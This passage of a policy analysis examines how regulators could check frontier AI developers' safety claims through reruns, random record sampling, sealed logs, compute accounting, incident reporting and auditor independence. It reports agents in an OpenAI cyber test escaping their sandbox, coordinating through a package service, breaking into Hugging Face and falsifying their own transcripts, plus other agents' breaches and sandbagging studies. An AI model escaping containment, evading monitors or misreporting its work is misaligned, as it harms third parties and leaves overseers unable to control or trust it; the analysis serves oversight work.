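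Still, imperfect tests can be useful. After incidents during internal use of a new long-running model, OpenAI paused that use and built evaluations from the failures. It reported that improvement on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. This is a developer's account of its own model, but it suggests that a test can provide some information about real behaviour even if the model sometimes recognises it as a test.

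### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Supporters and sceptics of reruns disagree about how well a rerun predicts what happens outside the test, which researchers could measure. An outside group could rerun several developers' safety tests before release, record its predictions, and compare them with matched situations in later use, as Hsu and Arnesen did for OpenAI. If its predictions were clearly more accurate than the developers' own figures, supporters would have a strong case. If both were wrong by about the same amount in the same direction, the rerun would have mostly repeated the error, as sceptics argue.

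Developers could also publish results for versions of a test with and without signs that it is a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one from 34% to 7% that peralice reports for Fable 5.2, they would need about 34 runs of each version. Detecting a drop as small as Fable 5.1's, from 57% to 53%, would take about 2,400 runs of each. Ruling out small distortions therefore takes far more runs than finding large ones.

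Comparisons with real use won't work for dangerous abilities, because few users try to use them and those who do rarely share the results. For these abilities, the best evidence would come from a larger version of the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, with models that underperform for many reasons and testers who have all the access a regulator might get. If the testers found all of 59 sandbaggers, they could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 95% of models like those. The final round of the original experiment had two sandbaggers. The larger experiment would also need many honest models, to check that the testers weren't catching sandbaggers just by accusing every model.

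## Does random selection work with so few developers?

Tax offices audit at random because they receive millions of returns and have time to examine only a few. A regulator of frontier AI has far fewer companies to watch. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, deliberately covers only "a handful" of developers. The European Union's AI Office oversees every provider of general-purpose models, but there are still few of them. In August 2026 the office wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

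Sceptics of random selection conclude that the regulator should examine every developer. If 3 of 12 developers file false reports and the regulator picks 4 at random, it has about a 25% chance of visiting none of the three. Illinois avoids that risk by requiring yearly audits of all the leading developers. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this requirement as pushing the bounds of American regulation. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary wants to go further and place EU safety teams inside the developers.

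Supporters of random selection can accept all of this, because inspectors who visit a company still have to choose which records to open. Suppose the invented company ran 40,000 internal agent sessions last quarter, which is probably more realistic than the 400 in earlier examples. If each session takes 45 minutes to read, reading them all would take 30,000 hours, which is a full quarter's work for about 58 inspectors at one company. Inspectors based permanently at the company would have the same problem.

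### What to sample

Published claims are the simplest thing to sample. A long system card may contain hundreds of factual statements. A regulator could pick 20 at random and give the developer a week to produce the evidence for each, which would discourage developers from publishing claims they have no evidence for. Nobody can remove claims before the draw, because the system card is already public.

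The records behind the claims are harder to sample because the developer holds the lists of those records. For each kind of record, inspectors need a second list to compare with the developer's.

| Claim | What to sample | Developer's list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. 3 successes in 10 attempts | Evaluation runs | Log of test runs | Requests received by the servers that run the model |
| B. At most one disallowed answer per million sessions | Flagged sessions that staff dismissed | Review queue | The filter's own record of flags |
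| C. The company monitored all agent sessions | Agent sessions | Monitoring log | Job records of every computing cluster |
| D. No reportable incident | Incident tickets | Ticket system | Security alerts and customer complaints |

For claim A, the list has to include runs that the company never reported. For claim B, dismissed flags are more informative than ordinary sessions, because the company can easily keep the count low by marking harmful answers as false alarms. But dismissed flags don't include the sessions that the filter missed.

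### Records missing from the list

Suppose the company left 800 of its 40,000 sessions unmonitored. If the list of sessions includes all 800, a random sample of 150 from it has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 26% if 720 of them are missing from the list, and to zero if all 800 are missing.

For this reason, financial auditors run two separate tests. To test occurrence, they start from an entry in the books and check that the event happened. To test completeness, they start from an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and check that the books include it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents and proves that records written only by the audited company cannot establish that all its agents' actions followed a policy.

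The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the company ran 39,200 sessions and monitored them all. In the second, it also ran 800 more on an unconnected cluster and left them out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so a checker who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in each. Claim C is true only in the first, so the checker can't safely conclude that it is true.

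### What a sealed log can prove

Companies can use cryptographic hashes so that nobody can change a log unnoticed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits or deletes an entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match.

The company could still tamper with an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. If it sends the latest hash to the regulator every night, the regulator can check the log against those hashes when it requests the file and detect later tampering or deletions. This adds very little data. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

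A seal can't restore an event that the software never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for sealed agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software itself writes a false record. They added a chain of hashes to a coding agent's log, then made the software leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

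Careful reading didn't solve the problem either. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and had three people read each copy. By majority vote, the readers recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched ones. An inspector who opens a randomly chosen session and finds an orderly record therefore has only weak evidence that it is unaltered.

A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the agent's software that captured what passed between the software and the model. In one set of runs, whose rules they had fixed in advance, comparing the ledger with the agent's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison also revealed unplanned omissions. In 19 of its 28 runs in that set, SWE-agent, a widely used agent, rejected some of the model's requests to use tools and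 recorded neither the requests nor the rejections.

These runs lasted at most seven minutes, in a laboratory where the researchers controlled the ledger. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A frontier developer would also run both the agents and the servers that answer them. If separate teams keep the agent and server records, comparing the two can expose one team's mistake, but managers who wanted to deceive a regulator might be able to alter both.

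### Rebuilding the list from computing and bills

Cloud providers' records are more independent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use providers' allocation logs, bills and usage figures to calculate how much computing each customer received:

computing operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A regulator could compare the result with the jobs a developer declares. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the jobs a developer declares for its own data centre must add up to the centre's total capacity.

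Totals can expose a large hidden job but not a few hundred missing sessions. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips, which provide about 22 million chip-hours in a quarter. If each of the 800 unlisted sessions used 5 chip-hours, together they used 4,000, or about 0.02% of the total, which ordinary idle time would hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) limits its methods to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly because sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. For claim C, checking totals therefore can't replace matching each cluster's job records to the monitoring log.

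Job records can also carry false labels. In an example from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a developer claims that 80% of its data centre is answering users when the whole facility is training a model. Measuring the electricity that chips draw might expose this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of declared jobs. The check worked when the recordings covered every declared job, but when one was missing, it could fail without raising any extra false alarms, so the operator had no sign that anything was wrong.

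### Who chooses the time and the questions

The regulator should draw the sample itself and give no notice. Nightly hashes already protect old records, so surprise mainly helps inspectors check things they have to see on the day, such as whether every cluster is connected to the monitor.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, had much less freedom. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Such an inquiry can answer the agreed questions well, but a company that helps choose the questions can steer investigators away from weaknesses they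 don't know about.

### An Indian test of random inspections

Inspectors who know their subjects well may do better by following their suspicions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to receive extra inspections. The other 479 stayed under the usual system, in which officials decided where to go. Each plant in the first group was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year. Officials couldn't choose which plants in the group received the extra visits.

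The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. When officials chose, they inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model the regulator's decisions and simulate other policies. They estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

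The threefold difference comes from the simulation, so it depends on the model's assumptions, but the weak effect of the extra inspections comes directly from the experiment. Officials' choices helped even though they had poor information about pollution. An AI regulator could know a dozen developers much better than the Gujarat officials knew 960 plants, so the case for targeted audits seems even stronger for AI.

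But the Gujarat officials were choosing which plants to inspect, whereas an AI regulator that visits every developer has to choose which records to check. An inspector who knows that a company is careless still doesn't know which of its 40,000 sessions has a faked review. Warning signs could help, such as a three-hour session that someone approved in nine seconds. Targeting sessions with such signs should work well for the problems they indicate.

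The Gujarat regulator also had a different goal, to reduce pollution, so visiting the worst plants made sense even if it learned little about the others. A regulator that wants to know what share of sessions a developer monitored still needs a random sample.

### Favouritism and blind spots

With so few companies, any decision to investigate one stands out, and the company may suspect a political motive. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the US administration put export controls on a leading AI company with little justification. It adds that a senior official expects to use them again on a company that does not "cooperate". If officials draw files at random, at the same rate for every developer, they can't search one company's files harder than another's. They could still be lenient with a favoured company when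 deciding whether to act on what they find.

Inspectors who know a few companies well can also become complacent. They may stop checking a team that has always been helpful, or keep searching incident tickets for "disabled logging" after engineers have started to call it something else. Nobody would have known to look for the SWE-agent omissions, for example. Random draws can include records that nobody suspects, provided they are on the list being sampled.

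Gujarat has since used random selection in another part of its system. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015 the state's pollution board introduced random checks of environmental auditors' reports by independent technical staff. An AI regulator could likewise choose some inspections at random and let inspectors use the rest of their time to follow their suspicions.

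### A quarterly spot check of one developer

The figures below are assumptions for the invented company. They allow 45 minutes to read an agent session, 4 hours to rescore a test, 6 minutes for a ticket and 12 minutes for a dismissed flag.

| Record | Number in the quarter | Inspectors choose | Chance chooses | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agent sessions | 40,000 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
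| Reported test scores | 200 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Incident tickets | 5,000 | 100 | 300 | 40 |
| Flagged sessions that staff dismissed | 650 | 0 | 150 | 30 |
| Rebuilding lists, interviews and writing up | – | – | – | 180 |
| Total | – | 155 | 620 | 500 |

Eighty percent of the items are selected at random. The 500 hours are roughly one inspector's full-time work for a quarter, so a regulator with 12 developers would need about 12 inspectors, plus managers and technical support.

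Throughout the quarter, the company sends the regulator a nightly hash of each list. On a day the regulator hasn't announced, the company hands over the lists. Inspectors check them against the hashes and the second lists, and a computer compares every job record with the monitoring log. The regulator draws its random sample only after these checks. It can base the draw on a public lottery result from the following day, which neither side could have known when the company handed over the lists. If the regulator has published its method, the company can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the records by hand. The company then has 48 hours to produce the sampled records.

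If 2% of the sessions have faked reviews, inspectors again have a 95% chance of catching at least one, or 78% if they recognise only half the fakes they see. The check on test scores is weaker, with a 41% chance of drawing at least one of 5 wrong scores. But the regulator returns to the same company every quarter, and if the company makes as many errors each time, that chance rises to 88% over a year. This repetition makes random checks more effective for a small group of developers than for ordinary taxpayers, who may never face a second random audit.

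The random draw has only about a 0.4% chance of including any given disastrous session, so when inspectors choose their 50 sessions, they should start with those in which an agent had access to model weights or could disable its own monitoring.

The results can also show whether to change the split between chosen and random sessions. If 10 of the 50 chosen sessions have faked reviews, compared with 3 of the 150 random ones, the inspectors' suspicions are useful and chosen sessions should get more of the inspectors' time. If the two rates are about the same, the inspectors are finding fakes no better than chance.

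Doubling the sample would be a poor use of extra staff if the lists were still incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that someone trying to avoid detection will choose the step where they are least likely to be caught. For a company with a hidden cluster, that step is compiling the list, so the regulator should first spend any extra hours checking bills and interviewing engineers.

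### Existing rules and proposals

A limited search found no regulator that inspects AI developers' records at random, and no proposal from 2025 or 2026 that one should. Australia announced plans for a frontier AI regulator in November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists duties that include independent evaluation and rapid incident reports but not random inspection, although the government has yet to publish draft legislation. The EU's AI Office can make binding requests for information if it states the purpose of each request and specifies what it wants. It might be able to request randomly chosen sessions this way, but its first requests concerned broad subjects such as security, outside evaluations and copyright.

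Research on how countries could verify an AI treaty comes closer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses rerunning some of the computing jobs a developer has declared, in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that they took place. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests an auditor might randomly sample training data to check where it came from. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes unannounced inspections, but only at its highest level of assurance. California could introduce random draws sooner by adding them to its criteria for independent verification organizations, though audits by these organizations remain voluntary.

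## Do incidents reach the regulator?

A random sample of records is unlikely to include the one that describes a disaster, so a regulator mostly depends on someone to report it. Supporters of incident reporting expect serious failures to become known because such failures have victims. Sceptics reply that an incident can expose a false claim only if someone notices the incident, the law requires a report, and someone files one.

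The effects of these conditions multiply. As an invented example, suppose people notice half of all serious incidents, 10% of those meet the legal definition, and developers report 90% of the ones that do. The regulator then hears about 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5% of serious incidents. If developers reported every incident that met the definition, the share would rise only to 5%. If the definition covered 80% of noticed incidents and the reporting rate stayed at 90%, the share would rise to 36%. In the best-documented case of 2026, the hard parts were also noticing the incident and fitting it to the legal definition.

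### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers whose only link to the outside was Artifactory, a service that fetched software packages for them. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that its public products use to block cyber attacks.

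The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent got Artifactory to send requests to the internet on its behalf. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents crashed Artifactory. The security staff who dealt with the crash didn't know that agents had been using the service as a message board. They rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8, agents had set up a new board.

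On July 10, an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over the weekend they spread through several of its computing clusters. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, reported it to law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. It knew then that the attacker was an AI agent system, but it did not know whose system it was.

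On July 19, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI said publicly the next day that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says OpenAI found out when it asked for the stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

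Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI (2026) said its own security team discovered the activity. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, replied in a letter that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The accounts partly describe different things, because the July 19 alert came while agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody disputes that Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, or that OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face had gone public.

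Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then examined what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had at first said that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Some therefore practised falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

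OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the signs from May. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report more bluntly, as describing several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The attack cast doubt on OpenAI's description of its test environment as "highly isolated", which the company repeated in its July 21 announcement. It also revealed that OpenAI's monitoring software, which read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, did not cover these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If OpenAI had published claim C, that it monitored all internal agent sessions, the attack would have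 proved the claim false.

### Why California's law didn't clearly require a report

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) require actual harm, and the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit any of them.

| Kind of event | Further condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes model weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
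| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Lost control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

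KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, ExploitGym. KQED leaves out the fourth kind of incident, which doesn't require an injury. The exclusion is also narrower than KQED suggests, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. ExploitGym is designed to make a model break into target software.

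A prosecutor could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, since agents got around its controls and falsified records of their own work. OpenAI could answer that the agents escaped by exploiting software flaws rather than by deceiving anyone, that the falsifications were small and aimed at a scoring program, and that a break-in that injured nobody doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. But OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" about loss of control, which would weaken that last point. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI did contact law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials heard about the attack even without a clear duty to report it.

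The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger. But the 24-hour rule applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Suppose an escaped agent is inside a hospital's computer system and might soon switch off equipment. Until a patient is hurt, the developer may have no duty under this act to warn anyone, unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

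The developer only has to give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to explain who noticed the problem or when the first signs appeared, details that would help a regulator judge the company's monitoring. The act also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim or the public. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires a hacked company to disclose the breach.

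Victims can report too, because the Cal OES portal accepts reports from the public. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Hugging Face could have filed a report on July 16, but it couldn't have named the developer.

The duty also applies only to companies above the computing threshold, and outsiders often don't know which companies those are. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, from public information in late January 2026. The act encourages but doesn't require companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

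### What came out later

OpenAI's agents also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The sites included a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access came to light in August, and the Australian government was notified in September.

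Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic found these cases itself. Meta also found that its systems had broken into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

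The largest count of incidents emerged in November from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is OpenAI's own count of cases, not a count of confirmed attacks. NPR reports that it is higher than what OpenAI had made public and what outside researchers had found.

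| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay | Claim it put in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from July 11 | The victim | 9 days until OpenAI made the connection | That OpenAI's tests ran in isolation |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | Probably OpenAI, in its review of past activity | About two months, with notice to the government the month after | That OpenAI's agents had misused few outside services |
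| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Up to about three months | That Anthropic's cyber tests stayed away from real targets |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI in some cases, outsiders in others | Not public | That such cases were few |

The doubt in the second and fourth rows concerns an update that OpenAI published on July 28. It mentioned "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, and nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. The update may have been accurate, because it described one type of misuse and gave the results of an unfinished review, while the later count covered every loss of control in testing. But a reader in July would have expected far fewer than 80, and the Australian access had already happened when OpenAI published the update. Even an honest report of what a company has found can therefore badly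 understate what occurred.

In July, KQED could find public disclosures of such failures from only OpenAI and Anthropic. The lack of disclosures from other developers is weak evidence that they had no failures. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### A true statement about a bad quarter

Suppose the invented company had the same incidents as OpenAI did between July and September. In those months, its agents broke into another company and took over one of the invented company's own research clusters, and its staff discovered that agents had entered a foreign government's health portal. If the company's lawyers take the narrower view of the fourth definition, claim D, that there was no reportable incident, is literally true for that quarter.

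The agents entered the health portal in June, but the company didn't discover this until August. If it signed claim D in mid-July for the previous quarter, April to June, the statement was at worst an honest mistake, because the duty to report begins when the company discovers the incident. SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report it has already filed, but has no procedure for correcting a statement that there was nothing to report.

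The attorney general could argue that claim D is misleading even if it is true, since it gives the impression of a quiet quarter. The outcome would depend on whether the reader should have known how narrow "reportable" is. A regulator would do better to ask for a statement that doesn't depend on the legal definition:

"Between July 1 and September 30, we found 6 cases in which an agent entered an outside system without permission. Outsiders told us about 2 of them before we noticed. The longest went unnoticed for 64 days. We searched the logs of all five computing clusters, but not those of contractors."

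Every part of this invented statement can be checked. If a third victim comes forward, the count of 2 is wrong. An auditor can compare the five clusters with the company's bills. The share of cases that outsiders noticed first is a rough measure of how well the company monitors, although six cases are too few for a precise estimate. A developer that reports no cases would have to describe where it looked.

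### Whether reporting punishes candour

A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will look worse if it publishes them. Thirteen days after OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, the 15 attorneys general demanded that it stop all evaluations of that kind. OpenAI's own figure of more than 80 appears in the introduction to California's complaint. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude from OpenAI's experience that it is safer not to count incidents.

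During its own inquiry, METR wanted to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. How candid a developer is may therefore depend partly on how gently others treat what it reveals.

OpenAI is a poor example of a company being punished for openness, however. It named itself as the attacker only after the victim had published an account and contacted law enforcement. The complaint alleges that OpenAI later refused to give the attorney general detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the state is pursuing OpenAI partly for withholding information, and leniency for companies that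 are open about incidents would not have protected it.

Aviation has dealt with the same conflict for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details from the reports before analysts use them.

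Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46*, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Serious accidents must be reported to investigators immediately under a separate rule. Protected reports therefore add near misses to what the mandatory system collects.

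SB 53 offers developers some of this confidentiality but no leniency for reporting. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The act also doesn't prevent the attorney general from using them in court. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but reporting promptly gives it no protection for the failure it describes.

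If California had adopted aviation's terms, OpenAI could have reported the unexpected internet access of late May under protection, because the company hadn't intended it and nobody outside the company had been harmed. The July attack would have been the equivalent of an accident, which isn't protected. The Australian case wouldn't have been protected either, because the agents took a third party's data. If a 10-day limit applied, that report probably also came too late.

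Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. American airlines employ tens of thousands of pilots, so a report about a missed instruction could be about almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and anyone in the field would recognise an anonymous account of 700 agents attacking a website for sharing models. Removing the name would do little to protect a developer, so protection would have to come from limits on how officials use the report. Leniency may also give a developer less reason to report than it gives a pilot, because a pilot may lose a career over one mistake, while a developer can treat a $1 million penalty as a business cost.

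### Proposals to widen the duty

In November 2026, a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that California expand incident reporting and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters reports that the panel also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company never logged. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting". Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

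Reporting speed has been the lesser problem so far. The table shows when a report on OpenAI's escaped agents would have been due under four rules, assuming each rule covered the event. The first set of dates counts from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. The second counts from May 31, the latest date that fits OpenAI's account of when an internal team noticed forbidden internet access.

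| Rule | Time allowed | Due, counting from July 20 | Due, counting from May 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, current law | 15 days | August 4 | June 15 |
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | July 25 | June 5 |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | July 23 | June 3 |
| California panel's proposal | 48 hours | July 22 | June 2 |

OpenAI went public on July 21, so it would have met the strictest deadline counted from July 20. If the deadline were counted from May 31, any of the rules would have required a report at least 26 days before the attack. The choice between a 2-day and a 15-day deadline matters much less than whether the law covers an escape that hasn't yet harmed anyone and whether one team's observation counts as the company's discovery. New York's wording helps with the second question because its deadline also runs from when a developer has good reason to believe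 an incident has occurred. A shorter deadline would be more useful in a case like the Australian one, where weeks may pass between discovery and notice.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI proposed its own amendment in August. The amendment would cover models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks.

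This definition would include the Hugging Face attack and probably the Australian one. It seems to leave out break-ins at the developer itself, because no third party is involved. Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory in late June and to an OpenAI research cluster in July, and neither event would clearly count. The Artifactory break-in was a warning two weeks before the attack, so a regulator trying to prevent attacks would want reports of internal break-ins too.

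If the duty to report is very broad, the few serious reports could get lost among trivial ones. Agents often probe the limits of their sandboxes, and an emergency office has few people who could tell an important case from a harmless one. California could require a prompt report when an agent enters an outside system or takes control of one of the developer's own systems, and ask only for counts of lesser escapes in the quarterly summaries that large developers already send. Inspectors could then check a sample of the logs behind those counts.

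The European Union already has a broader definition. Under Article 3 of its AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers to report these incidents without undue delay. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement. It also calls for follow-up reports at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident.

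An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count as a cybersecurity breach under the code even if no one was injured. But the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was also involved. If only the internal model had been involved, the company could have argued that the European reporting duty didn't apply.

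To make incidents more likely to be noticed, signatories to the code also commit to looking for serious incidents in outside sources, such as police and media reports, and to making it easier for users and other third parties to report them. Under that approach, a developer running cyber evaluations when Hugging Face published its account on July 16 would have had reason to check its own logs that day.

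## Do auditors stay independent of the companies they check?

Developers sometimes miss their own incidents or have no duty to report them, so lawmakers are turning to outside auditors. Illinois lets the developer hire and pay its auditor, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have the largest developers hire theirs. An auditor who reports embarrassing findings about a client may lose next year's contract, which would be hard to replace in a market with perhaps a dozen frontier developers.

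The auditor could please the client without lying. In the audit of claim C, the auditor found 8 agent sessions without a transcript and 6 with faked reviews. If the auditor accepted the company's argument that "monitored" only meant that a transcript was stored, it would report 8 failures instead of 14 and could call that substantial compliance.

People disagree about who should choose auditors, who should pay them, and who should punish auditors who go easy on a developer. There are four main options.

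| Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What a lenient checker risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Its licence or reputation | A strict checker risks losing clients |
| The state, from a list of private auditors | All developers, through a common fund | Future assignments | The state has to judge the auditors' work |
| The state, using its own testers | Taxpayers or a levy | Public trust | Scarce staff and political pressure |
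| An insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own money | Harm may exceed what the insurer can pay |

### Competing verifiers

The best argument for letting developers choose their auditors comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, who calls her idea "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how it would work. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers to check for them, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. The government doesn't have to write detailed technical rules, which it would probably get wrong and which would soon be out of date. Competition is supposed to improve the methods, since a verifier that finds a faster way to search agent logs can offer a better audit at a lower price. If a verifier lets dangerous practices through, the government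 can take away its licence.

Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a version of this idea into model legislation. Its paper *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the company that builds a model, the organisation that tests it and the body that sets the standard should all be separate. Fathom wants verifiers to check whether developers do what they claim and also to test the models with their own tools. Fathom has a stake in the outcome. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it sponsored an earlier version of SB 813.

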